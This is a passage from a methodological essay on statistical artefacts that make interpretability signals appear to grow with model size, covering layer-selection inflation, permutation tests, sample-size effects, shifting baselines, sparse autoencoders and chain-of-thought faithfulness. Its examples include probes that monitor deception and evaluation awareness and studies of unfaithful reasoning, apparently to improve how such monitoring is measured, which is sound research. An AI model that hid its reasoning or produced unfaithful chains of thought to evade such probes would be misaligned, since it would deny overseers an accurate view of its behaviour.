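The effect of correlation between layers on a trend depends on how the effective number of layers changes with model size. If the 26-layer and 80-layer models both behave as though they had 10 independent layers, the expected best distance is 0.054 in each and selection creates no trend. If they behave as though they had 5 and 15, the distances are 0.045 and 0.059. Both distances are less inflated than they would be if every layer were independent, but the gap between them is no smaller. Correlation removes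 the false trend only to the extent that a deeper model's extra layers repeat the information in its other layers. Researchers can't determine this from the published layer count, which is a good reason to estimate the chance maximum from the activations.

### Reporting the distance from 0.5

Chaudhary and colleagues plotted the absolute distance of the AUROC from 0.5, so 0.35 and 0.65 both appear as 0.15. Even without a search, a single uninformative layer has an expected distance of 0.023 (first row of the table), although its expected AUROC is 0.5. Searching then picks the largest deviation in either direction, which nearly doubles the number of ways to get a high score.

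Measuring only the distance from 0.5 also discards the sign, which is a more serious loss. A probe with an AUROC of 0.35 ranks ordinary prompts above test prompts, the reverse of its training labels. If a small model scores 0.40 and a larger one 0.65, the distances are 0.10 and 0.15, and the plot shows modest growth in what looks like one ability, even though the small model's probe ranked the prompts in the wrong direction. Manek describes his own AUROCs as measuring separability "up to polarity" because he built the probe from the answer token but scored it by averaging over the whole prompt, and the sign may not carry over.

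A researcher can avoid the problem by fixing the probe's direction on the training data and plotting the signed AUROC. If the sign is arbitrary, the researcher can choose it using a separate set of labelled prompts before the final test.

### A simulation with no signal

Gröger and colleagues tested the effect of depth in isolation. They built pairs of synthetic models from independent random numbers, each with 2 to 128 layers, and computed CKA for every pair of layers. Although the models had nothing in common, the maximum CKA was higher with 128 layers than with 2. When they calibrated the maximum itself, the score stayed stable across depths.

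Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum did not work. Each pair still has about a 5% chance of exceeding its own threshold by luck. Two 2-layer models have 4 pairs, so usually none of them does. Two 128-layer models have 16,384 pairs, so about 800 will, and taking the maximum selects the most extreme of these. Because the researcher chooses the pair for its high score, a correction that assumes the pair was chosen in advance is no longer valid.

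The simulated layers were independent, so the inflation in the simulation is a worst case. The simulation shows that depth alone can raise a reported maximum, but not by how much in a trained model.

### Choosing the layer on separate data

One remedy is to keep the prompts that choose the layer apart from the prompts that produce the reported score:

1. Split the labelled test prompts into two parts, keeping paraphrases of the same question together.
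2. Score every layer, and every other option, on the first part. Choose the best combination and fix its sign.
3. Score only that combination on the second part and report the result.
4. Swap the two parts, repeat, and average the two results.

If the best layer is chosen on different prompts from those used to compute the reported AUROC, the expected AUROC with no signal is 0.5, however many layers the model has. Training the probe on separate data is not enough. Chaudhary and colleagues did that, but they chose the best layer using the same prompts on which they reported AUROC.

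Splitting 400 prompts in half makes the estimate less precise, raising the standard error from 0.029 to 0.041 on each half. The method will sometimes choose a layer that isn't the true best, so the result can be slightly lower than the best layer would give.

In practice the correction may be small. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recover properties of words, such as the last letter, from 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They divided the examples into three folds and chose the layer for each fold using the other two. The ordinary best-layer accuracy was only 0.001 to 0.019 higher, and the excess did not increase with depth, partly because they probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, so deeper models had no more layers to choose from. After this correction, the effect of asking the model about the property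 still grew with model size in all four tasks where they tested it.

The correction can be much larger when there are few items. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied whether Mistral-7B arranges demographic groups internally as the groups' survey answers would suggest. He measured the match as a rank correlation at 1,089 locations, 1,024 of them attention heads. There were only 169 groups, divided among six types. For groups defined by race and religion, the best head had a correlation of 0.45, but held-out estimates ranged from 0.21 to 0.32. For groups defined by age and party, the correlation fell from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63.

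Robbani also compared the best of 1,024 heads with the best of 33 residual-stream locations, which is similar to comparing a deep model with a shallow one. For age and party, the best head scored 0.23 higher before correction and 0.13 higher when both searches used the same held-out procedure. Heads still scored higher in five of the six types, so the unequal searches had exaggerated a real difference.

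### Shuffling once and recomputing the maximum

The other remedy uses all the data and calibrates the search itself. It is called a max-statistic permutation test:

1. Score every layer with the true labels and record the maximum, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the labels once, give the same shuffled labels to every layer, refit all the probes and record the new maximum.
3. Repeat the second step at least 200 times.
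4. Compare $T_{\text{obs}}$ with the shuffled maxima, using the same threshold, rescaling and p-value as for a single score.

If the search included token positions or regularisation strengths, every repetition must include them too.

All layers must use the same shuffle to preserve the correlations between them. If each layer had its own shuffle, the layers would behave as if they were independent, so the null maximum would usually be too high and the correction too large for deep models. Each model also needs its own null distribution, because depth and the correlations between layers differ between sizes.

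Robbani also ran this test. With shuffled groups, the 95th percentile of the highest correlation among the 1,024 heads was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of group. All six observed maxima were higher, although the one for race and religion was only just significant after correction ($p = 0.0155$, compared with less than 0.0005 for four of the others).

Refitting every probe hundreds of times can take a lot of computation, but it is unnecessary for probes whose predictions are a linear function of the labels, such as those fitted by least squares. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses the test to look for benchmark questions in a model's training data, computes one matrix per layer for each split of the data, then multiplies each new set of shuffled labels by that matrix. The paper estimates that 1,000 shuffles for a 24-layer model take seconds on a laptop. This method doesn't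 work for logistic regression, so the test is slower for many of the probes that researchers use.

When a probe is trained on one dataset and tested on another, researchers also have to decide which labels to shuffle. Shuffling the test labels measures only the chance variation from a finite test set. An arbitrary direction may also separate the real test classes because it tracks some other property, such as prompt length. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that prompt length alone gives an AUROC of 0.584 on the evaluation-awareness benchmark. To account for this, a researcher can shuffle the training labels, recompute the direction at every layer and score it against the true test labels. The resulting null distribution may be considerably wider than the standard error of 0.029 suggests.

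### Fixing one relative depth

A simpler method is to measure every model at the same relative depth, for example halfway through. This avoids the search and so removes selection inflation, but it assumes that the signal sits at the same relative depth in models of every size. Manek found that the best layer for evaluation awareness moved from near the end of the smaller Qwen 2.5 models to near the start of the largest. If a signal of constant strength moved this way, a measurement at 90% depth would show it declining with size, and one at 10% depth would show it growing.

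In Acharya and colleagues' experiments, whether the effect of asking the question grew with model size depended on which layers they probed. The effect did not grow measurably in the first quarter of each model, but in the second half it grew in all four tasks. A study that measured only at 10% depth would have found no growth, while one at 80% would probably have found it.

Measuring an equal number of evenly spaced layers in each model, as Acharya and colleagues did, is a reasonable compromise. It keeps the number of options constant and lets the best layer move, although 12 layers can locate a peak only to within about 8% of the model's depth. The best of the 12 scores is still inflated, so the researcher needs held-out selection or the max-statistic test. Plotting the signed score at every measured layer lets readers see whether a rising maximum comes from a broad band of layers or a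 single spike.

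## How many examples each model gets

Having too few examples tends to make a probe's score too low, whereas a search over layers tends to make it too high. The shortfall can differ between a small model and a large one even when both get the same number of examples. In the accounting identity, it is part of the estimation error, $E$. Researchers also rarely end up with the same examples at every size, because they discard unusable responses and large models cost more to run.

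### Whether wider models need more examples

Because a wider model gives a linear probe more weights to fit, it would seem to need more examples. For ordinary least squares without regularisation, theory gives the size of the effect. Suppose the activations are normally distributed and the target is a linear function of them plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Training on $n$ examples instead of unlimited data then adds, on average,

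$$\sigma^2 \, \frac{d}{n-d-1}$$

to the squared error on new examples. With 10,000 examples, the added error is about 10% of the noise variance at width 896 and about 450% at width 8,192. A study that gave both models 10,000 examples could miss a signal in the wider one altogether.

For this reason, Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, scaled his probes' training data with model width, normally using 350 tokens per dimension. The probes predict which tokens a model will get wrong. His score is a correlation that measures the part of that prediction the model's output confidence doesn't already reveal, and he treats values up to 0.15 as undetected.

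He tested the effect of sample size on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, which has a width of 896 dimensions. Between 150 and 450 tokens per dimension, the score stayed near 0.15. It then rose to 0.215 at 600, 0.232 at 800 and 0.248 at 1,000. The signal therefore emerged between about 403,000 and 538,000 training tokens.

The seven probes trained at 150 tokens per dimension all scored too low by a similar amount, because they shared the same small training set and differed only in their random starting weights. The standard deviation across them was only 0.005, which made the low scores look reliable. Neither comparing these probes nor resampling the test items could reveal the shortfall, which can be detected only by changing the amount of training data.

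A comparison with chance can miss the problem too. Carmichael found that probes trained on shuffled labels in GPT-2 averaged 0.014. If shuffled labels give a similar score in Qwen, a score of 0.15 from too few examples would easily pass a permutation test, despite being far below the 0.248 that more data produced.

Sample size can determine whether this signal appears to grow. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored 0.214 at 350 tokens per dimension. The table compares that score with three measurements of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, including an earlier one at 190 tokens per dimension.

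| Tokens per dimension, 0.5 billion | Score, 0.5 billion | Score, 14 billion | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 0.134 | 0.214 | +0.080 |
| 600 | 0.215 | 0.214 | −0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.248 | 0.214 | −0.034 |

The last row doesn't establish a decline, because the larger model might also have improved with more data. Its seven probes split into two groups, with scores near 0.185 and 0.251, so a difference of 0.03 means little.

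These results don't support the idea that the wider model needs more data. The wider model, with 14 billion parameters, already scored 0.194 with only 68 tokens per dimension, or about 348,000 in total. With the same total, the narrower model had about 389 tokens per dimension but scored only around 0.15. Using equal samples would therefore have given the narrower model too little data and produced apparent growth of about 0.04.

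The sudden rise may come from more training steps rather than more data. Carmichael trained every probe for 20 passes over its data, in batches of 4,096 tokens. The probe with 150 tokens per dimension therefore got about 660 training steps, while the one with 1,000 got about 4,400. Training the small-sample probes for longer would show whether they lacked examples or only training time.

### Learning curves as a control

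A learning curve plots a probe's score against the number of training examples. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured these curves for 20 models in five families, using between 32 and 1 million labelled examples. Their six tasks included recognising false statements and harmful requests. Within each task, they scored every probe on the same 36,000 test examples.

Probes generally needed fewer labels on larger models. For each Qwen 2.5 model, Wu and Wei estimated how many labels a probe needed to get halfway from chance to its best score on the false-statement task. A probe that reads every layer needed 8,177 labels at 0.5 billion parameters and 243 at 72 billion, although its number of weights rose from 21,504 to 655,360. A simpler probe that reads one layer at the last token needed 1,788 labels at 0.5 billion parameters and 15 at 72 billion.

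The least-squares formula doesn't predict this, probably because it leaves out regularisation and the distance between the two classes. A regularised probe need not estimate every weight well. The classes may also lie further apart in larger models, relative to the other variation in the activations, so that fewer examples are enough to find the direction between them.

Equal samples can therefore exaggerate growth. For the all-layer probe, Wu and Wei fitted the formula

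$$1 - \text{AUROC} = F + (0.5 - F)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad F = A N^{-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, $D$ is the number of labels and $F$ is the error that remains with unlimited labels. For Qwen 2.5 on false statements, $A = 0.147$, $\alpha = 0.216$ and $B = 3{,}427$. These constants give the following scores:

| Labels for each model | AUROC, 0.5 billion | AUROC, 72 billion | Apparent growth |
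|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.11 |

With 1,000 labels each, more than half of the apparent growth comes from the small model's probe being further from its best score. With 32 labels, both probes are close to chance and almost all the growth disappears. The formula is approximate, with a typical error of 0.030 and a worst error of 0.115, but the measured curves also show that the smallest model's probe needed far more labels. It took about 310,000 to reach an AUROC of 0.80, compared with about 480 for the largest model's probe.

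The correction doesn't transfer easily between studies. For models of 8 billion parameters, the fitted number of labels needed to get halfway ranged from about 140 in the Qwen 3.5 family to 1,200 in Qwen 2.5. The number also doesn't always fall with size. In Qwen 2.5 it was 975 at 3 billion parameters and 2,132 at 7 billion, so comparing those two models on few labels could understate growth. The kind of probe matters too. With 32 labels on the 72-billion-parameter model, the last-token probe's AUROC was 0.28 higher than the all-layer probe's.

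A researcher can check for these problems by building a learning curve for each model:

1. Set aside one test set and use it for every model and sample size.
2. Draw training sets of increasing size, for example by doubling, and use the same examples for every model. Repeat with several random draws.
3. At each size, choose the regularisation again and train until the probe stops improving.
4. Compare the models where both curves have levelled off. If either is still rising at the largest sample, report the whole curves and make no claim about the size of the growth.

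A curve can flatten and then rise again as the sample size grows. Carmichael's curve was flat while the training set tripled, then rose by more than 40% in the next step. The range of sample sizes should therefore be wide. The amount of optimisation shouldn't change with sample size. Wu and Wei trained their all-layer probes for at least 12,000 steps at every sample size.

Pilot data can help in choosing a training set size, but the estimates are rough. In one example, *On the data requirements of probing* compares the language model BERT with a copy damaged by training on scrambled sentences. The recommended training set ranged from 17,331 to 49,647 examples, depending on the size of the pilot, although about 1,000 gave enough statistical power to detect the difference between the two models.

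### Filters that keep different items at each size

Researchers often discard responses that they can't parse, that are incorrect, or that don't follow the instruction. Small models fail more often, so the filter removes more of their responses. For example, Manek's smallest Llama model gave many unusable answers, which such a filter would remove. If the discarded items differ from the ones kept, filtering can make the signal appear to grow with model size even when it hasn't changed.

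Suppose a researcher instructs two models to lie on 400 prompts and keeps only the responses that contain a lie. Half the prompts call for a brief lie, such as one false date, and half for an elaborate cover story. In both models, a probe detects 60% of the brief lies and 90% of the elaborate ones. The small model produces most of the brief lies but few of the cover stories.

| | Small model | Large model |
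|---|---|---|
| Brief lies kept, out of 200 | 180 | 180 |
| Elaborate lies kept, out of 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Lies detected | 126 | 270 |
| Detection rate | 63% | 75% |

The detection rate rises by 12 percentage points only because the mix of lies changes. For each kind of lie, the probe works equally well in both models. A filter can also hide growth. If a researcher keeps only correct answers, the small model's sample will consist mostly of easy questions, while the large model's will include hard ones. If the probe works best on easy questions, this difference lowers the large model's score relative to the small model's.

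The distortion depends on how much the kept and discarded responses differ, and the difference is sometimes small. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a score based on output probabilities for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 0.782 over 916 correct responses and 0.754 over 372 wrong ones. Discarding the wrong ones would raise the model's average only from 0.774 to 0.782.

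*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that predict, before a model starts writing, whether it will answer correctly. The positive examples are the questions the model gets right, so their number differs between models. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, a probe trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scored 0.762 on that set and 1.000 on AIME, a much harder competition. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.502 on AIME. A small model solves few competition problems, so the perfect score probably depends on a handful of correct answers. With 5 correct answers among 90, for example, an AUROC at chance level has a standard error of 0.13.

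The simplest control is to report how many items of each kind pass the filter at each model size. A researcher can then compare the models on the items that passed for both. In the example, if all 200 items that passed for the small model also passed for the large one, the detection rate on those items is 63% for both models. However, this comparison covers only tasks that the small model can do.

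To cover a broader set, the researcher can calculate a rate for each kind of item and average the rates using the same weights for every model. Weighting brief and elaborate lies equally gives 75% for both models. This works for detection rates but not directly for AUROC, which also compares positive examples of one kind with negative examples of another. It also assumes that the small model's 20 elaborate lies are typical of those it failed to produce.

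### Exaggeration in small samples

Large models are expensive to run, so researchers may test them on fewer items. That makes the scores noisier without making them higher on average. But the reported average rises if researchers report only statistically significant scores, because a noisier score has to be larger to reach significance.

Suppose a probe's true AUROC is 0.54 in both a small and a large model, and a researcher tests the small model on 1,000 items of each class but the large one on only 50 of each. The standard error is about 0.013 for the small model and 0.058 for the large one. The small model's score is significantly different from chance in about 87% of such studies, and the significant scores differ from chance by an average of about 0.043, close to the true 0.04. The large model's score is significant in only about 11%, and the significant scores differ from chance by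 an average of 0.14. Someone who read only the significant results would conclude that the signal more than triples with size.

Simulations in other fields agree with this arithmetic. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* reports that significant effects averaged 1.4 times their true size when a study had a 46% chance of detecting the effect, and 1.8 times when the chance was 22%. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* reports an exaggeration of about 3.5 times at a 10% chance. Part of that exaggeration arises because the measure ignores the sign of each estimate, so it would come to 1.4 even if researchers reported every result.

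A researcher can calculate the likely exaggeration before running the large model. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes how to find the power, the expected exaggeration and the risk of getting the sign wrong for a given sample size. The calculation must use an effect size that is plausible on other grounds, because the observed effect may already be exaggerated and would make the study look more powerful than it was. Reporting every model size tested, whatever the result, removes the cause of the bias.

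### Testing the difference between two models

Papers sometimes support a claim of growth by noting that a signal is statistically significant in the large model but not in the small one. This is a mistake, as Gelman and Stern (2006) explain in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*, because two results can fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold even when the difference between them is well within the noise.

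Suppose a probe's AUROC is 0.04 above chance in a small model and 0.09 above chance in a large one, each with a standard error of 0.03. The small model's effect is 1.3 standard errors from zero ($p = 0.18$) and the large model's is 3 ($p = 0.003$). If the two estimates are independent, the growth and its standard error are

$$0.09 - 0.04 = 0.05, \qquad \sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.03^2} \approx 0.042$$

The observed growth is 1.2 standard errors from zero ($p = 0.24$). Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.13, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight decline to more than twice the observed growth.

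Checking whether the two models' error bars overlap can miss real growth, so it isn't a reliable substitute for calculating an interval for the difference between them. According to an article in The Psychologist, when the effects are independent, the combined width of the two separate intervals is usually about 40% greater than that of the interval for their difference.

If both models processed the same items, a paired comparison can be much more precise. Items that are hard for one model's probe are often hard for the other's, so part of the noise cancels. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences with their standard errors and correlations. With a correlation $r$ between the two estimates, the standard error of the difference is

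$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the example falls to 0.030 and the p-value to 0.10. With a correlation of 0.7, they fall to 0.023 and 0.03, which would make the growth significant. Pairing also reduces the number of items needed for a conclusive study. If the true growth is 0.05, an unpaired study would need about 5.6 times as many items as the example to have an 80% chance of detecting it, while a paired study with a correlation of 0.7 would need about 1.7 times as many.

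AUROC compares pairs of items, so it isn't an average of item scores and its correlation between models is awkward to calculate. A paired bootstrap avoids the problem:

1. Take the test items that both models processed. If the large model can run on only some of them, choose those at random in advance.
2. Draw items with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, keeping the number in each class fixed. Use the same draw for both models.
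3. Calculate each model's AUROC on the draw and subtract the small model's from the large model's.
4. Repeat at least 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval for the growth.

If the interval excludes zero, the difference between these two models is unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of test items. Showing a trend requires more models.

Paraphrases and other related items must stay together, as in a permutation test, so the researcher should draw whole groups. To compare several models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between groups as well as the differences between models. This method assumes that any two questions in the same group are equally correlated, which may not hold if some groups are more repetitive than others.

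This bootstrap keeps the trained probes fixed, so it leaves out the variation that comes from which training examples were sampled. To include it, a researcher can repeatedly draw new training sets from a larger pool, use the same sets for both models, and refit both probes each time, repeating any search over layers.

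## Baselines that change between the small and the large model

A confidence interval for growth accounts for noise in the two scores, but not for a difference in their baselines. Many signals are measured relative to a baseline, such as how much better a probe does than a classifier given only the text, how many times more often a model refuses after steering, or what share of the variation in the activations a method reproduces. The baseline usually depends on the model as much as the score does. If it changes with size, the reported effect can grow while the quantity of interest stays the same. In the accounting identity, this is a change in $I$, what the instrument measures besides the property.

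### How a moving reference creates growth

Let $S$ be the score and $B$ the baseline. Researchers usually report a difference, a ratio, or a share of some total:

$$D = S - B, \qquad R = \frac{S}{B}, \qquad V = 1 - \frac{E}{T}$$

In the last form, $E$ is the error that remains and $T$ is the total variation. Now suppose that $S$ and $E$ are identical in a small model (1) and a large one (2). The reported effects still change:

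$$D_2 - D_1 = B_1 - B_2, \qquad \frac{R_2}{R_1} = \frac{B_1}{B_2}, \qquad V_2 - V_1 = E\left(\frac{1}{T_1} - \frac{1}{T_2}\right)$$

A baseline that falls with model size raises both the difference and the ratio, and a total that rises with model size raises the share explained. In the hypothetical example below, four models all refuse 60% of requests after steering and differ only in how often they refuse without it.

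| Refusals without steering | Refusals with steering | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 30 points | 2 |
| 10% | 60% | 50 points | 6 |
| 2% | 60% | 58 points | 30 |
| 0.5% | 60% | 59.5 points | 120 |

As the baseline $B$ approaches zero, the difference between the signal $S$ and the baseline approaches $S$, but the ratio $S/B$ grows without bound. The ratio's slope with respect to $B$ is $-S/B^2$, so a small error in a small baseline can change the ratio a lot. If the signal is 60%, an error of 1 percentage point barely changes the ratio when the baseline is 30%, but when the baseline is 2%, it changes the ratio from 30 to 20 or 60.

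Errors of that size are normal. With 200 unsteered prompts and a true refusal rate of 2%, the expected number of refusals is 4, with a standard deviation of 2. About 2% of such samples contain no refusals, which leaves the ratio undefined. The noise also pushes the ratio up on average, since 20 and 60 average to 40 rather than 30. A larger model with a lower baseline can therefore have a larger expected ratio even if steering has no stronger effect, both because the denominator is smaller and because noise inflates the ratio more.

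The difference and the ratio can trend in opposite directions. If steering raises refusals from 10% to 30% in a small model and from 40% to 70% in a large one, the difference grows from 20 points to 30, but the ratio falls from 3 to 1.75. The simplest protection is to plot $S$ and $B$ as separate lines, so that readers can see which one changed. The same applies to concept injection, where the baseline is the false-alarm rate.

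### A probe compared with a text-only classifier

In the Gemma 3 deception study, the baseline changes between the small and large models. Kumar compared his activation probes with a text-only classifier, a logistic regression on weighted word counts. He reported the probe's gain in AUROC over this classifier, so subtracting the gain from the probe's score gives the text-only score.

| Model size | Probe | Text only | Gain |
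|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.999 | 0.557 | 0.442 |
| 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.552 | 0.446 |
| 12 billion | 0.999 | 0.486 | 0.513 |
| 27 billion | 1.000 | 0.478 | 0.522 |

The gain rises by 0.080 between the smallest and largest models because the probe's score rises by 0.001 and the text score falls by 0.079. Kumar interprets this in two incompatible ways. In the caption to his results, he notes that a text score below 0.5 "mechanically inflates the boost". In the main text, he takes the rise as a sign that larger models "encode deception in ways increasingly distinct from surface text features".

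The caption is more accurate, but it accounts for only part of the rise. A text classifier can't be less informative than guessing, so a fairer baseline would not go below 0.5. The gains would then be 0.442, 0.446, 0.499 and 0.500, a rise of 0.058. This remaining rise comes from the text score's decline from 0.557 to chance, which may itself be noise. If Kumar scored the text classifier on the same 400 test items as the probe, each text score has a standard error of about 0.029. Treating the models as independent, the text score's full drop of 0.079 is then 1.9 standard errors, close to the threshold for statistical significance.

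Kumar's data split may help explain the scores below 0.5. Each question appears twice, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to lie. Kumar describes the splits as balanced by label but doesn't mention keeping the two copies together. If one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a word-based classifier can learn to associate the question's topic with the training copy's label, which is wrong for the test copy. A stronger cue in the small models' wording could mask this effect. Splitting by question would test this explanation.

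If the decline is real, however, and larger models word their lies in a way that is harder to tell from honest answers, an activation probe would be more valuable as a monitor. But that would be a change in the models' text, and it couldn't show that the internal signal had grown, because the probe was already at its ceiling at 1 billion parameters.

### Variance explained by sparse autoencoders

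A sparse autoencoder tries to break activations into interpretable parts. It rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the original vector from them. Researchers often judge the reconstruction by the share of variance it explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{SSE}}{\text{SST}}$$

SSE is the total squared error, and SST is the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from 2026, compares this score in two Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. It is one person's experiment with one training run per condition, so its results illustrate the problem but don't establish a trend. The results below are for a middle layer, with 8 features active per token.

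| | 70 million | 410 million |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained ($R^2$) | 0.807 | 0.961 |
| Squared error per token | 43.7 | 161.3 |
| Total variance per token | 226.7 | 4,131.1 |
| Error relative to the vector's length | 0.509 | 0.576 |

The $R^2$ makes the larger model look almost fully explained, but the squared error is 3.7 times as large as for the smaller model. $R^2$ rises because the total variance is 18 times as large. If the total variance had stayed at the smaller model's 226.7, the larger model's error would have given an $R^2$ of 0.29.

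Dividing by variance is reasonable when a larger model's activations have larger entries throughout, because it puts the models on a common scale. Here, though, the extra variance is very unevenly spread. The logged participation ratio is 3.96 for the small model's layer and 1.18 for the large one's, even though the large one has 1,024 dimensions. A ratio of 1.18 means that a single direction accounts for at least 85% of the variance. An autoencoder that reproduced only that direction, but did so perfectly, would score at least 0.85, which is higher than the small model's actual score.

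Another test in the log measured how much information the reconstruction preserves for the rest of the model. Replacing the activations with their reconstruction increased the model's prediction loss by 66% in the small model and 76.5% in the large one. By this measure the reconstruction was worse in the large model, the opposite of the trend in $R^2$. The two measures disagreed in this way at all six sparsity settings, from 8 to 256 active features, although the confidence intervals overlapped at 8. With 32 active features and ten times as much training data, the loss increased by 10.2% in the small model and 8.0% in the large one, so the large model's worse result in the original test was at least partly due to undertraining.

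This behavioural test also has a changing baseline, because it divides the increase in loss by the model's original loss, which is usually lower in larger models. If a reconstruction adds 2.0 to the loss in both models, that is a 57% increase from a loss of 3.5 but a 67% increase from a loss of 3.0. According to the log, differences in original loss affect comparisons between models. Reporting the absolute increase alongside the percentage would let readers check for this effect.

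### Chain-of-thought faithfulness

The best-documented case concerns chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer, rather than activations. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't observe that process directly, so they measure a proxy for faithfulness and compare it across models.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They cut the reasoning short at various points, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same regardless, the model may have reached it before writing the reasoning. In their 175-billion-parameter model, the reasoning changed the answer in over 60% of algebra problems from the AQuA dataset,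 but in less than 10% of questions from three school science datasets.

To compare model sizes, they used a cheaper measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought:

$$U = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{answer}_i^{\text{without}} = \text{answer}_i^{\text{with}}\right]$$

A higher $U$ counts as less faithful reasoning. The paper measured $U$ on models with up to 175 billion parameters. On seven of eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model, and on six of them it did so more often than any other size. The paper concludes that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

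One reason given for using the quicker measure was that it ranked the eight tasks in nearly the same order as the full tests. But the full tests used only the largest model. A measure that ranks tasks correctly within one model can still rank models incorrectly, because models of different sizes differ in ways that don't vary between tasks.

One such difference is a preference for certain answer letters. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on three families of open models. The smallest model, a 70-million-parameter Pythia, gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 100% of the questions in ARC-Easy, one of the science sets. By this measure its reasoning was completely unfaithful, but it was choosing the same letter almost every time, and its accuracy was 22.8%, slightly worse than guessing. In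 their copy of TruthfulQA, the correct option was always A, and the model scored 100% without reasoning. Its score fell to 26% when they shuffled the options.

Bentham and colleagues removed this bias in two ways. One was to show the options in a different order with and without reasoning, so that a model that always picks the same letter gives different answers. When the Pythia models saw the same order both times on ARC-Easy, agreement between their answers with and without reasoning fell from 99% at 70 million parameters to 31% at 2.8 billion, which would look like a large improvement in faithfulness. With different orders, agreement was between 23% and 27% at all six sizes, about what guessing would give. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which answered most questions correctly, changing the order lowered agreement only from 91.1% to 89.2%.

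Their other correction divides $U$ by a baseline:

$$U_{\text{norm}} = \frac{U}{N}$$

$N$ is the share of questions on which the model, answering without reasoning, picks the same letter after the options are reordered. After this correction, the high unfaithfulness of the small models largely disappeared, but unfaithfulness still rose with size in Llama 2. Across all models and tasks, the normalised score correlated closely with accuracy, with an $R^2$ of 0.74, compared with 0.025 for the raw score.

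That correction itself divides by a baseline, $N$, that changes with model size. For a model that always picks the same letter, $N$ is 1. For a model that always finds the right answer among four options, the letter stays the same only when the right answer lands in the same position, so $N$ is about 0.25. Moving from one extreme to the other quadruples $U_{\text{norm}}$ even if $U$ stays the same, so part of the correlation with accuracy is built into the formula. The conclusion doesn't depend on this effect, because the version with different option orders has no such denominator and its correlation with accuracy was even stronger, with an $R^2$ of 0.862.

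### Agreement between accurate answers

Accuracy affects how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, because two correct answers to the same question are always the same. If the model's accuracy is $a$ without reasoning and $b$ with it, the two answers must agree on at least $a + b - 1$ of the questions. Lanham and colleagues' largest model scored 96% on ARC-Easy both ways, so its answers had to agree at least 92% of the time, however faithful its reasoning was.

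A more informative baseline is the agreement expected from two unrelated attempts with the same accuracies. With $m$ options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, this is

$$U_{\text{exp}} = ab + \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{m-1}$$

The next table applies this formula to Bentham and colleagues' results for Llama 2 on ARC-Easy, using four options and the version with different option orders.

| Model size | Accuracy without, with reasoning | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Excess | Excess as share of possible |
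|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 74.7%, 71.0% | 67.3% | 55.5% | 11.7 points | 0.26 |
| 13 billion | 81.6%, 79.0% | 75.4% | 65.8% | 9.6 points | 0.28 |
| 70 billion | 91.6%, 91.1% | 89.2% | 83.7% | 5.5 points | 0.34 |

Observed agreement rises by 22 points, but expected agreement rises by 28, so higher accuracy alone is enough to produce a rise of this size. Whether the signal still grows after correcting for this depends on the correction. The excess of observed over expected agreement falls by half, but dividing that excess by the gap between expected agreement and 100% gives a measure that rises by about a quarter. Some excess would appear even with perfectly faithful reasoning, because questions differ in difficulty and a model tends to get the easy ones right both times. These figures aren't enough to determine whether larger Llama models reason less faithfully.

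Lanham and colleagues could reply that accuracy is the explanation rather than a flaw in the measure. They had predicted that a model would rely less on reasoning when it could answer confidently without it. In a separate experiment with addition problems, agreement rose with model size on each task and, at a given size, was higher for easier sums. This fits their prediction well and supports the claim that capable models need written reasoning less on easy tasks.

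The inference from less reliance to less faithfulness is weaker. A model could work through the same steps internally without writing them down, so its written reasoning would be unnecessary but still accurate. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning produced after the answer isn't necessarily unfaithful, and that they had no independent way to know the model's real reasoning. Bentham and colleagues object that if the measure were right, a more accurate model would almost automatically be less faithful.

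### A different measure in reasoning models

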